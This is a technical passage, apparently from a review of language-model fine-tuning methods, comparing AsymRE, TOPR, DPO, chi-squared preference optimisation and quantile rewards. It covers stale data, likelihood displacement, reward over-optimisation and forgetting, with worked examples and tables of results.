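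If the anchor moves, the penalty no longer serves its other purpose of preserving the starting model's behaviour. Neither OAPL nor the GRPO run in its experiments had a penalty for moving away from the original model, because the only aim was a higher score on problems with checkable answers. A fixed anchor is safer when the reward comes from an imperfect model of human judgement, since with a moving one the policy would eventually exploit any mistake in the reward, given enough rounds. With a moving anchor, the number of rounds also matters as much as β. If each round still reached its optimum, copying the weights twice as often would have the same effect on the final policy as halving β.

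## Learning more from successes than from failures

A correct solution stays correct whichever model wrote it, so a model can benefit from imitating correct solutions from an older policy. Old mistakes are less useful because the current model may no longer make them. Training on such mistakes lowers the probability of text the model already rarely writes, which helps little and can continue indefinitely. Two methods from 2025 therefore give old failures less influence than old successes.

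### Why old failures keep pushing

If a policy has one logit per response, each update on a response with advantage A changes that response's logit by A(1 − π) times the learning rate, where π is the response's probability. The change shrinks to zero as a success's probability approaches 1, but grows as a failure's probability approaches 0. With an advantage of −1, an update lowers the failure's logit by 0.5 times the learning rate when its probability is 50%, 0.99 times at 1% and 0.9999 times at 0.01%.

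Fresh sampling limits this problem because the model rarely samples low-probability responses. The average push is then π(1 − π), which falls from 0.25 to 0.0099 to 0.0001 in the same three cases. In a fixed dataset, the failure appears just as often however unlikely it becomes under the model.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, prove that reusing a failure never reduces its gradient with respect to the logits, and that its probability falls exponentially. They also compare the total weight of the positive advantages with that of the negative ones. If the positive weight is larger, training can settle at a stable policy. If the two are equal, the logits generally drift forever, and if the negative weight is larger, no stable point exists. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the two weights exactly equal, so group-relative training on a fixed dataset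 is at the boundary between the stable and unstable cases.

In a real model, all responses share the same weights, so lowering the probability of a failure can raise the probability of text that nobody has sampled or scored. Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a fixed set of its own answers to school maths problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but then the model collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed to find the result.

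### Asymmetric REINFORCE: lower the baseline

The method that Arnal and colleagues proposed in June 2025, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), subtracts slightly less than the mean reward. The advantage becomes

A = r − (mean reward − δ).

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The ordinary advantages are 0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for a wrong one. Adding δ = 0.1 changes them to 0.85 and −0.15. The successes now have a total weight of 1.7 and the failures 0.9, whereas both totals were 1.5 before.

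Arnal and colleagues work out where this leads when each response has its own logit, the data is fixed and the baseline is a constant V. If V is below the sampling policy's mean reward, training converges to

π(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (mean reward − V),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is at least as good as the sampling policy, and it usually keeps several responses. When V reaches the mean, the set of surviving responses suddenly shrinks, typically to the single response with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V). Above the mean, the result depends on the starting point and can be worse than the sampling policy.

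A baseline just below the mean can still eliminate the best response. In the version of the three-answer example where subtracting the mean failed, the data contains A at 2%, B at 93% and C at 5%, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The mean reward is 0.578. Suppose the developer trains until the policy settles, samples a new dataset from it, and repeats:

| Baseline V | Distance below the first mean | A after one round | A after seven rounds |
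|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.578 | 3.5% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.178 | 1.1% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.578 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the baseline from 0 to 0.4 speeds up progress, because each later round multiplies the odds of A over B by 3 instead of 1.67. But any baseline above 0.444 removes A in the first round, and later rounds can't bring it back. Arnal and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists, but a developer can't calculate it without knowing the rewards of all the responses.

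Their simulation with 100 possible actions showed the same trade-off. The sampling policy's mean reward was 0.54 and the best action's was 0.999. In a single round, performance tended to improve as the baseline rose towards the mean, but never exceeded about 0.89. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final performance than baselines of 0.5 or less, and training with a baseline at or above the mean got stuck after the first round.

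Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths and refreshed the sampler every 250 updates. All seven runs without a shift collapsed, while a shift of 0.1 kept training stable. The rewards were 1 and −1, so a shift of 0.1 corresponds to δ = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smaller positive shifts gave higher training accuracy and, to a lesser extent, higher test accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved similarly.

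These experiments show that a small shift can prevent a collapse, but not that it works better than other methods for handling stale data. Lei and colleagues tested AsymRE with only one baseline setting, on data 32 to 47 updates old. AsymRE averaged 48.4% across their seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, but did worse than GRPO on three of them. MinPRO and M2PO both scored above 58% at the same lag.

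### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE: let old failures fade

AsymRE weakens every failure for a prompt by the same amount, including mistakes that the current model still makes. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues published in March 2025, instead weakens each failure according to how unlikely it has become. It gives a response with a positive reward a weight of 1 and a response with a negative reward a weight of

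min(π(y)/μ(y), 1).

The table compares TOPR with other choices for a response that has become ten times less likely or ten times more likely since the sampler wrote it:

| Method | Success, ratio 0.1 | Success, ratio 10 | Failure, ratio 0.1 | Failure, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full importance ratio | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
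| Ratio capped at 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The model most needs to relearn good responses that have become unlikely, but an importance ratio would almost remove them from the update, so TOPR gives them full weight. It weights failures by the ratio, capped at 1. The ratio falls as a failure becomes less likely, which weakens the push against it, and the cap prevents a single failure from dominating an update. Le Roux and colleagues prove that TOPR's objective has an upper bound, and that any minimum weight above zero for failures would remove that bound. Repeated updates on a failure still lower its probability, but the analysis by Huo and colleagues implies that it falls roughly like 1/t after t updates instead of exponentially.

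TOPR kept improving on the school maths problems where uncorrected REINFORCE collapsed. Training only on the correct responses was also stable but reached substantially lower accuracy. Training with full importance ratios did as well as TOPR under the default limit on gradient size. But with a much looser limit and 60% failures in the data, it made the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it.

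Le Roux and colleagues then varied the balance between successes and failures. They built two datasets of 50,000 responses each, one with 10% correct responses and the other with 50%, and used the baseline to change how much the successes counted. For example, if half the responses are correct, a baseline of 0.6 turns rewards of 1 and −1 into advantages of 0.4 and −1.6, so the successes have 20% of the total weight. For both datasets, accuracy was highest when the successes had about 10% to 20% of the weight. It dropped markedly when they had more than 50%.

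This seems to contradict AsymRE, which always gives successes more than half of the weight. The taper probably explains much of the difference, since a developer can include many failures if each one has less influence once the model has learned to avoid it. The baselines also differ, as AsymRE calculates a mean for each prompt, while TOPR used one baseline for the whole dataset. Giving failures more weight in TOPR therefore also shifts training towards hard problems, which have the most failures. Le Roux and colleagues used this effect by keeping only one correct response per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with failures. Over several rounds of sampling and training, this raised accuracy on school maths to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

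TOPR may work less well on long responses because it uses the ratio of the whole response. The experiments allowed at most 512 tokens. If each token of a 5,000-token failure has become just 0.1% less likely, the failure's weight is 0.007, so it would have almost no effect on training. Huo and colleagues avoid this in their method, DRPO, by using the average log-probability per token. A failure keeps its full weight until this average falls below a threshold, and then its weight decays exponentially. DRPO doesn't need the sampler's probabilities, so it can also use failures from an unknown source.

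Huo and colleagues compared the methods on the number puzzle Countdown, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions. With eight attempts per puzzle, the model solved 15.7% of puzzles when trained with DRPO and 14.4% when trained with either AsymRE or a variant of TOPR. The gap is small, and the model solved few puzzles with any method, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on larger models.

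### The baseline shift as pessimism

Lowering the baseline adds δ to every advantage, so the average update splits into two parts:

average of (r − mean + δ) ∇log π = average of (r − mean) ∇log π + δ · average of ∇log π.

The second part is supervised fine-tuning on all the sampler's outputs, good or bad. Le Roux and colleagues had already shown that lowering the baseline acts like a KL penalty, pulling the trained policy towards the sampling policy, and Yao and colleagues interpreted AsymRE as REINFORCE plus a regularisation term. Cao and colleagues later connected this term to pessimism, the standard remedy for gaps in the data in offline reinforcement learning.

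The maths problem whose data never contains the correct answer, 18, shows why imitation helps. If the model moves 99% of its probability to unseen answers, the variance loss doesn't change, but the imitation term does. The log-probabilities of the two answers in the data, 12 and 15, each fall by log 100, which adds 4.6δ to the loss. The imitation term therefore discourages the model from moving probability to answers outside the data. The penalty is the same whether the probability moves to the correct answer, 18, or to a wrong one, such as 21.

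Cao and colleagues express this as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the rewards that make that policy look worst, with a penalty for rewards that disagree with the data. Under certain conditions, training with the shifted baseline finds the learner's best policy in this game. An unseen answer can't look attractive, because the opponent can give it a low reward.

This improves the guarantee for the KL-regularised version of the method. Without the shift, the error bound requires all-policy coverage. With it, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

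J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) ≤ constant × [C(π) + (H + B)² · log(N/ζ)] / √n

for any comparison policy π whose own KL penalty is not too large. C(π) is the chi-square divergence between π and the data, summed over positions, and n is the number of prompts. H and B again limit the rewards and the scaled log-ratios, and N measures the size of the set of candidate policies. Only the coverage of π matters, so single-policy coverage is enough. In the maths problem, C is 0.67 for "always answer 12". For "always answer 18" it is infinite, so the bound promises nothing.

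The result assumes that the return includes the KL penalty, transitions are deterministic, and the log-ratios of all candidate policies are bounded. The candidates must include the optimal policy. They must also include every geometric mixture of any two candidates, a condition that a real network may not satisfy. The shift must also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the theorem uses a shift of δ = 0.0044, less than a tenth of the shift that stabilised the Llama runs.

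The original AsymRE had no KL term, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The theorem on the two ways to keep the optimal policy in place implies that a group-mean baseline doesn't even do that without a KL term. Pessimism is still a plausible explanation for why the shift helped, since the imitation term is present with or without the KL term.

### What a large shift costs

As δ grows, the differences between rewards matter less and the model increasingly copies the old policy. In the eight-response example, δ = 0.25 gives successes an advantage of 1 and failures an advantage of 0, so the model learns only from successes. With δ = 1, the advantages are 1.75 and 0.75, so the model imitates the failures too. By the formula above, training would settle at 44% correct answers. With δ = 10, it would settle at 27%, barely above the old policy's 25%.

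Hard prompts reach this point first. If all eight responses are wrong, their mean reward is 0, and any positive shift δ gives each an advantage of δ. The model would learn nothing from such a group under GRPO, but AsymRE trains it to imitate all eight wrong answers. A developer can avoid this by dropping groups with no correct response.

Even a shift that only weakens the failures may cost something, because failures help to preserve diversity. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on only its correct responses or only its wrong ones. The table shows the share of test problems from the MATH dataset that it solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts:

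| Training signal | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of their weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Rewarding a correct response takes probability from every alternative, including other correct solutions. Penalising a wrong response moves probability from it to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. This works well if the model already gives good alternatives substantial probability, and Zhu and colleagues caution that they tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at reasoning. Performance also declined after hundreds of updates on failures alone, but not when the updates included successes at a tenth of their usual weight.

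The failures in this experiment came from the current model or a very recent version of it, so training pushed the model away from each mistake less as the model stopped making it. The result doesn't show that old failures are equally useful, but it is a reason to reduce the weight of each one individually rather than discard them all. The type of mistake also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

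## Learning from a fixed set of preferences or scored answers

Sometimes a developer can't sample new answers, because people have to judge each one or because the only data is an old log. A *preference dataset* contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A *scored dataset* gives each answer a numerical reward. Fitting the regularised return works in principle for scored answers from any source, but it requires each prompt's optimal value, V*. OAPL estimates V* from eight answers per prompt, but a fixed dataset often has only one or two.

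### Removing the partition function

At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, every answer satisfies r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + V*. Subtracting this equation for one answer from the same equation for another gives

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β [log π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) − log π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)].

V* contains the partition function and is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, A and B have rewards of 1 and 0.6. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises them from 1:18 to about 3:1. This calculation doesn't use any information about answer C.

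*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this to preference labels. It assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Replacing the rewards with log-ratios gives a loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − β log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

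DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's log-ratios serve as the rewards (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*).

REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses numerical rewards for both answers. It minimises the squared error between the two sides of the equation above. They designed it for repeated rounds of sampling, but the same loss works on a fixed dataset.

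*Direct reward optimisation* (DRO), from Pierre Richemond and colleagues in the same year, needs only one scored answer per prompt. It uses the same squared loss as the regression objectives, but replaces V* with V(x), the prediction of a second network trained alongside the policy.

If the value network memorised every prompt, it could set V(x) equal to the reward, and the loss would be zero without any change to the policy. DRO therefore depends on a value network that generalises from similar prompts. Quantile rewards avoid this problem by making the partition function known in advance.

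### What a preference label leaves out

A preference label doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, so reward differences of 0.01 and 1 can produce the same label. Many votes on the same pair would reveal the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, about 60% of people would prefer A to B if A's reward were 0.4 higher. But most datasets have only one vote per pair. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, so the probability ratio has no finite target. REBEL, which uses the scores, stops raising the odds of the preferred answer in this example once they have grown by a factor of 55.

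A preference label also omits how good the answers are. Two excellent answers and two terrible ones can produce the same label, so DPO may teach the model to prefer the better of two bad answers. REBEL also loses this information because it uses only the difference between the rewards. DRO keeps it by comparing each reward with an estimate of the reward achievable on that prompt.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

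Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.05. After training, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.005. The ratio of preferred to rejected has risen from 2 to 10, so DPO's loss has fallen, but 0.095 of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had risen to 0.50 and the rejected one had stayed at 0.05.

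*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It can't happen in a simple policy with a separate logit for each answer, because each update raises the preferred answer's logit and lowers only the rejected one's. But in a neural network, answers share features, so an update that separates two similar answers can shift probability to a third.

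A language model represents the text so far as a vector and gives each token a vector of its own. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the token vectors have two features, agreement and emphasis, and training moves the text vector by three times that difference:

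| Token | Agreement, emphasis | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1, 0 | −1.5 | 85% | 30% |
| Never | −1.5, 1 | −5.25 | 5% | 0.04% |
| Yes | 1, 0 | +1.5 | 10% | 70% |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement. The model now ranks "No" above "Never" by a much wider margin, but its most likely answer is "Yes".

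Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and repeated the experiment with ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it.

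For longer answers, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖².

In one experiment, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' probabilities fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the fall, although earlier researchers had suggested it as a warning sign.

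Safety training with DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two answers to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. For these prompts, DPO then taught the model to reject one refusal in favour of another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

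The models had written these answers themselves just before training, so data from an outside source wasn't the cause. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training, since DPO often improves general instruction-following. It is most dangerous when both answers in a pair share the property the developer wants to reinforce.

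### How often the data needs refreshing

Several comparisons in 2024, including studies led by Tang, Song, Xu and Tajwar, found that online training on preferences beat offline training. These comparisons often changed the algorithm as well as the data, for example by comparing DPO with PPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues used DPO for both online and offline training of Pythia models to summarise internet posts. The offline run learned directly from human preferences. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new preference pair.

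Both runs started from the same model and took the same number of gradient steps with the same settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online run's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when training used smaller fractions of the preferences. A second pass over the offline data didn't close the gap. Sampling from the finished offline model and training on the new pairs improved that model further, without any more human judgements.

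Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the sampler received new weights. They call the cases between offline and online *semi-online*. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One set trained on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the responses. The maths columns show accuracy, and the chat columns show benchmark scores from an AI judge.

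| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2 | 54.3 |

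On maths, refreshing every 100 updates was enough to close the gap. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates recovered most of it, though the better interval differed between the two benchmarks. Refreshing every 100 updates made chat training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered the whole dataset, and 100 updates meant about three passes over the same answers. The number of times the model trains on each answer may therefore matter as much as the number of updates.

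Some of the gap may come from updating the reference policy rather than from the refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes updated the reference policy together with the sampler, which an offline run can't do. In online maths training with a fixed reference, response length could collapse and performance fall.

*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite ranking in a 9-billion-parameter European language model trained on preferences between its own outputs. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model and varied more. The paper attributes this to a reward model external to the policy. The differences are small, but they suggest that fresh answers help only if they can be scored reliably.

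### Why online training usually does better

The gap in the summarisation experiment is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same human judgements as offline DPO, so scoring new summaries with it can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline and online training have the same best policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies.

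One explanation for the gap between offline and online training is coverage. DPO penalises leaving the reference policy only through answers in the data, so it can't directly penalise probability that moves to other answers. Online training samples some of those answers and corrects the model. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods like DPO need broader coverage than online ones for this reason. Swamy and colleagues object that adding an explicit KL penalty, computed from fresh samples, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. They also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This objection is weaker, because the same regulariser restrains different answers when the data changes.

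Another explanation is that a separate reward model learns more from the preferences than DPO does. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from the same starting network. One gave a single score to a whole answer, another added up token log-probabilities, and the third used DPO's log-ratios. The first was the most accurate on held-out preferences and the third was the least. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

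*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) also identifies the separate preference model as a key factor. Its method, DP3O, first trains such a model, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities without new sampling. A label of "60% prefer A" restores some of the information that a single vote leaves out. If this works broadly, developers could get part of the benefit of online training from a fixed dataset.

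Swamy and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is more accurate, even when it starts from the same network as the policy, because judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. The reward model only has to learn the simple rule for judging, and online training then searches for a policy that scores well under it. Offline training has to learn to write good answers directly from the comparisons, which is harder. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

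Two further tests used tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, summaries were two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward measured how closely the summary's words matched a human-written one, so a judge would need to know the reference text and could simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement. Coverage could also explain the two-word result, because a dataset can cover short answers more easily. The word-matching test is better evidence that the difficulty of judging matters, since its summaries were of normal length.

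The maths results from Lanchantin and colleagues need a different explanation, because a program checks every new solution. Fresh sampling therefore adds information, and there is no reward to learn. The simplest explanation is that the starting model's answers don't show which of the later model's solutions are wrong. However, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that even online preference methods are limited by what the model itself produces. For example, more sampling won't help if the model never writes a correct proof.

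### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model makes larger errors on answers unlike those in its training data, and training favours the answers it overrates. The measured reward then keeps rising while the true quality falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. DPO has the same problem even without a separate reward model, because its log-ratios amount to a learned reward.

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but it can stay small even when the policy moves a lot of probability to a rare answer. If a policy moves 10% of its probability to an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, the KL divergence is only about 1.06, while the chi-square divergence is about 10,000.

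The chi-square divergence matters because it limits how far errors in the reward model can grow. Let w = π/π_ref. The average size of the error under the new policy equals the average of w × error size under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(average of w²) × √(average squared error) = √(1 + χ²) × √(average squared error),

with the averages taken over the reference policy's answers. A reward model that is accurate on the data therefore stays fairly accurate for the new policy if χ² is small. A small KL divergence gives no such assurance.

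Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. With 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives 50% to a safe answer with reward 0.5 and 49% to a worthless one. Two rare answers have 0.5% each. The developer knows that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. There is about a 13% chance that neither appears in the comparisons, in which case the reward model may pick the wrong one. The table shows the policies that would follow:

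| β | Safe answer, KL | Overrated answer, KL | True reward, KL | Safe answer, χ² + KL | Overrated answer, χ² + KL | True reward, χ² + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.00 | 95% | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 | 78% | 2% | 0.39 |

The reference policy's true reward is about 0.26, so training with the KL penalty at β = 0.1 makes the model worse than it was before. It also reduces the probability of every answer in the data, so over-optimisation can cause likelihood displacement too. Raising β to 0.2 helps, but the penalty also starts to limit how much probability the model gives the safe answer. As the amount of data grows and the rare answers become rarer, DPO with its best β approaches the safe answer's reward exponentially more slowly than the chi-squared method.

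*Chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO) makes a small change to DPO. It replaces each log w in the loss with w + log w, and it clips the difference between the two answers' terms to a range based on the largest possible reward. The added w comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log w comes from a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the partition function still cancels.

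With a suitable β, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × √((1 + χ²(π)) · log(N/ζ) / n)

for a chosen comparison policy π. Here J is the true expected reward without a penalty, n is the number of comparisons and N is the number of candidate policies. Like the guarantee for the lowered baseline, this one needs only single-policy coverage. In the example, 1 + χ² is 2 for "always give the safe answer" and 200 for "always give the excellent one". The method can therefore compete with the safe answer after a modest number of comparisons, but not with the excellent one.

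The guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the answers, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the candidate policies include the optimal policy for the new penalty. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The developer doesn't know this, but a default β still gives a somewhat weaker bound.

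Pessimism also limits how much the model can learn. Under the chi-squared penalty, no answer's probability can rise by much more than a factor of 1 + R/β, where R is the largest reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, the limit is around 100, whereas a KL penalty allows increases of up to about e¹⁰⁰. A factor of 100 is enough if the reference policy already produces good answers 1% of the time, but not if it almost never produces them.

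Adding an imitation term to DPO is another form of pessimism, similar to the lowered baseline in AsymRE. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that this term isn't enough in general. The method's guarantee requires the set of candidate policies to be convex, which is unrealistic for a neural network, and it fails on a version of the four-answer example.

### Fresh data and forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already has, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on maths, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and performance on unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left performance on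 the unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

In a further experiment on the science questions, training on fresh data did more to limit forgetting than learning from wrong answers did. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers both used fresh samples and forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a preference loss that also uses wrong answers, both used fixed data and forgot more.

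Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far the model has to move from its starting point. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 40%, another correct answer with probability 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50% of the time. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives the correct answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, at a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the starting model. Copying a teacher that always gives the second correct answer also makes the model fully accurate, but the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model.

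In the language-model experiments, a curve based on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification task, it explained 96%. Fine-tuning on the fully correct labels closest to the original model, which could be calculated for this small task, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. So a fixed dataset doesn't have to cause forgetting if its answers are close to what the model would write. The study didn't test online training on stale data.

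Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, come closer to that case. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the models' own correct answers. When all the answers came from the starting model, forgetting was severe. When the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of models trained on a stronger model's answers. Asynchronous training usually refreshes its data much more often, so training on moderately stale data probably keeps most of this benefit.

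The failure with the starting model's answers may not contradict the theory that removing a model's wrong answers gives the correct policy closest to that model. The theory assumes training on all the correct answers, in their original proportions. The experiment used at most five per prompt and trained on them twice, which can make a model copy those particular answers too closely. Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so distance from the starting model doesn't fully explain forgetting.

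A developer can also mix the model's own outputs into a fixed dataset. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on a sequence of tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average score on earlier tasks by 13.93 points. Replaying the model's own outputs limited the drop to 2.29 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.65 points with a budget of 10%.

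Training on fresh data doesn't always preserve old skills. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, fully online DPO on chat requests lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The same training on a model that had already learned from maths problems lowered it from 58.7% to 33.3%. These runs used a learned reward that favoured longer answers, whereas the studies of forgetting used rewards that a program could check. Training on chat and maths prompts together gave a maths accuracy of 57.3%.

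## Quantile rewards

DPO, DRO and OAPL can't compute the partition function Z exactly, so DPO cancels each prompt's optimal value, V* = β log Z, DRO predicts it, and OAPL estimates it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) instead changes the reward so that Z is the same known number for every prompt. QRPO can then learn from single scored answers in a fixed dataset, whichever model wrote them.

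### Why the partition function is hard to estimate

Z adds up π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Grouping the answers by reward gives

Z = average of exp(r/β) over the rewards of the reference policy's answers.

So a developer only needs to know how the answers' rewards are distributed. They can estimate this from a sample of answers, but the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, high rewards. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, an answer two standard deviations above the mean contributes e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as much to the sum as an average one. A small sample usually contains none of the answers that make up most of the sum.

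Matrenok and colleagues calculate the error for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With a large number n of sampled answers, the estimate of β log Z has a standard deviation of about

β √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes around e¹⁰⁰ answers per prompt, which the paper gives as roughly 10⁴⁰.

### Replacing the reward by its rank

If the distribution of rewards were known, Z would follow from it without any sampling. QRPO therefore converts each reward to a *quantile reward*,

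q(y) = the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y.

For continuous rewards, the quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are always spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer has a quantile of at most 0.3 when it is among the lowest-scoring 30% of the reference policy's answers, and by definition this happens 30% of the time. The same holds for any other share, whatever the original rewards looked like. Averaging exp(q/β) over an even spread gives

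Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This number depends only on β. Substituting it into the squared loss for the regularised optimum gives the QRPO loss:

average over the data of [q(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]².

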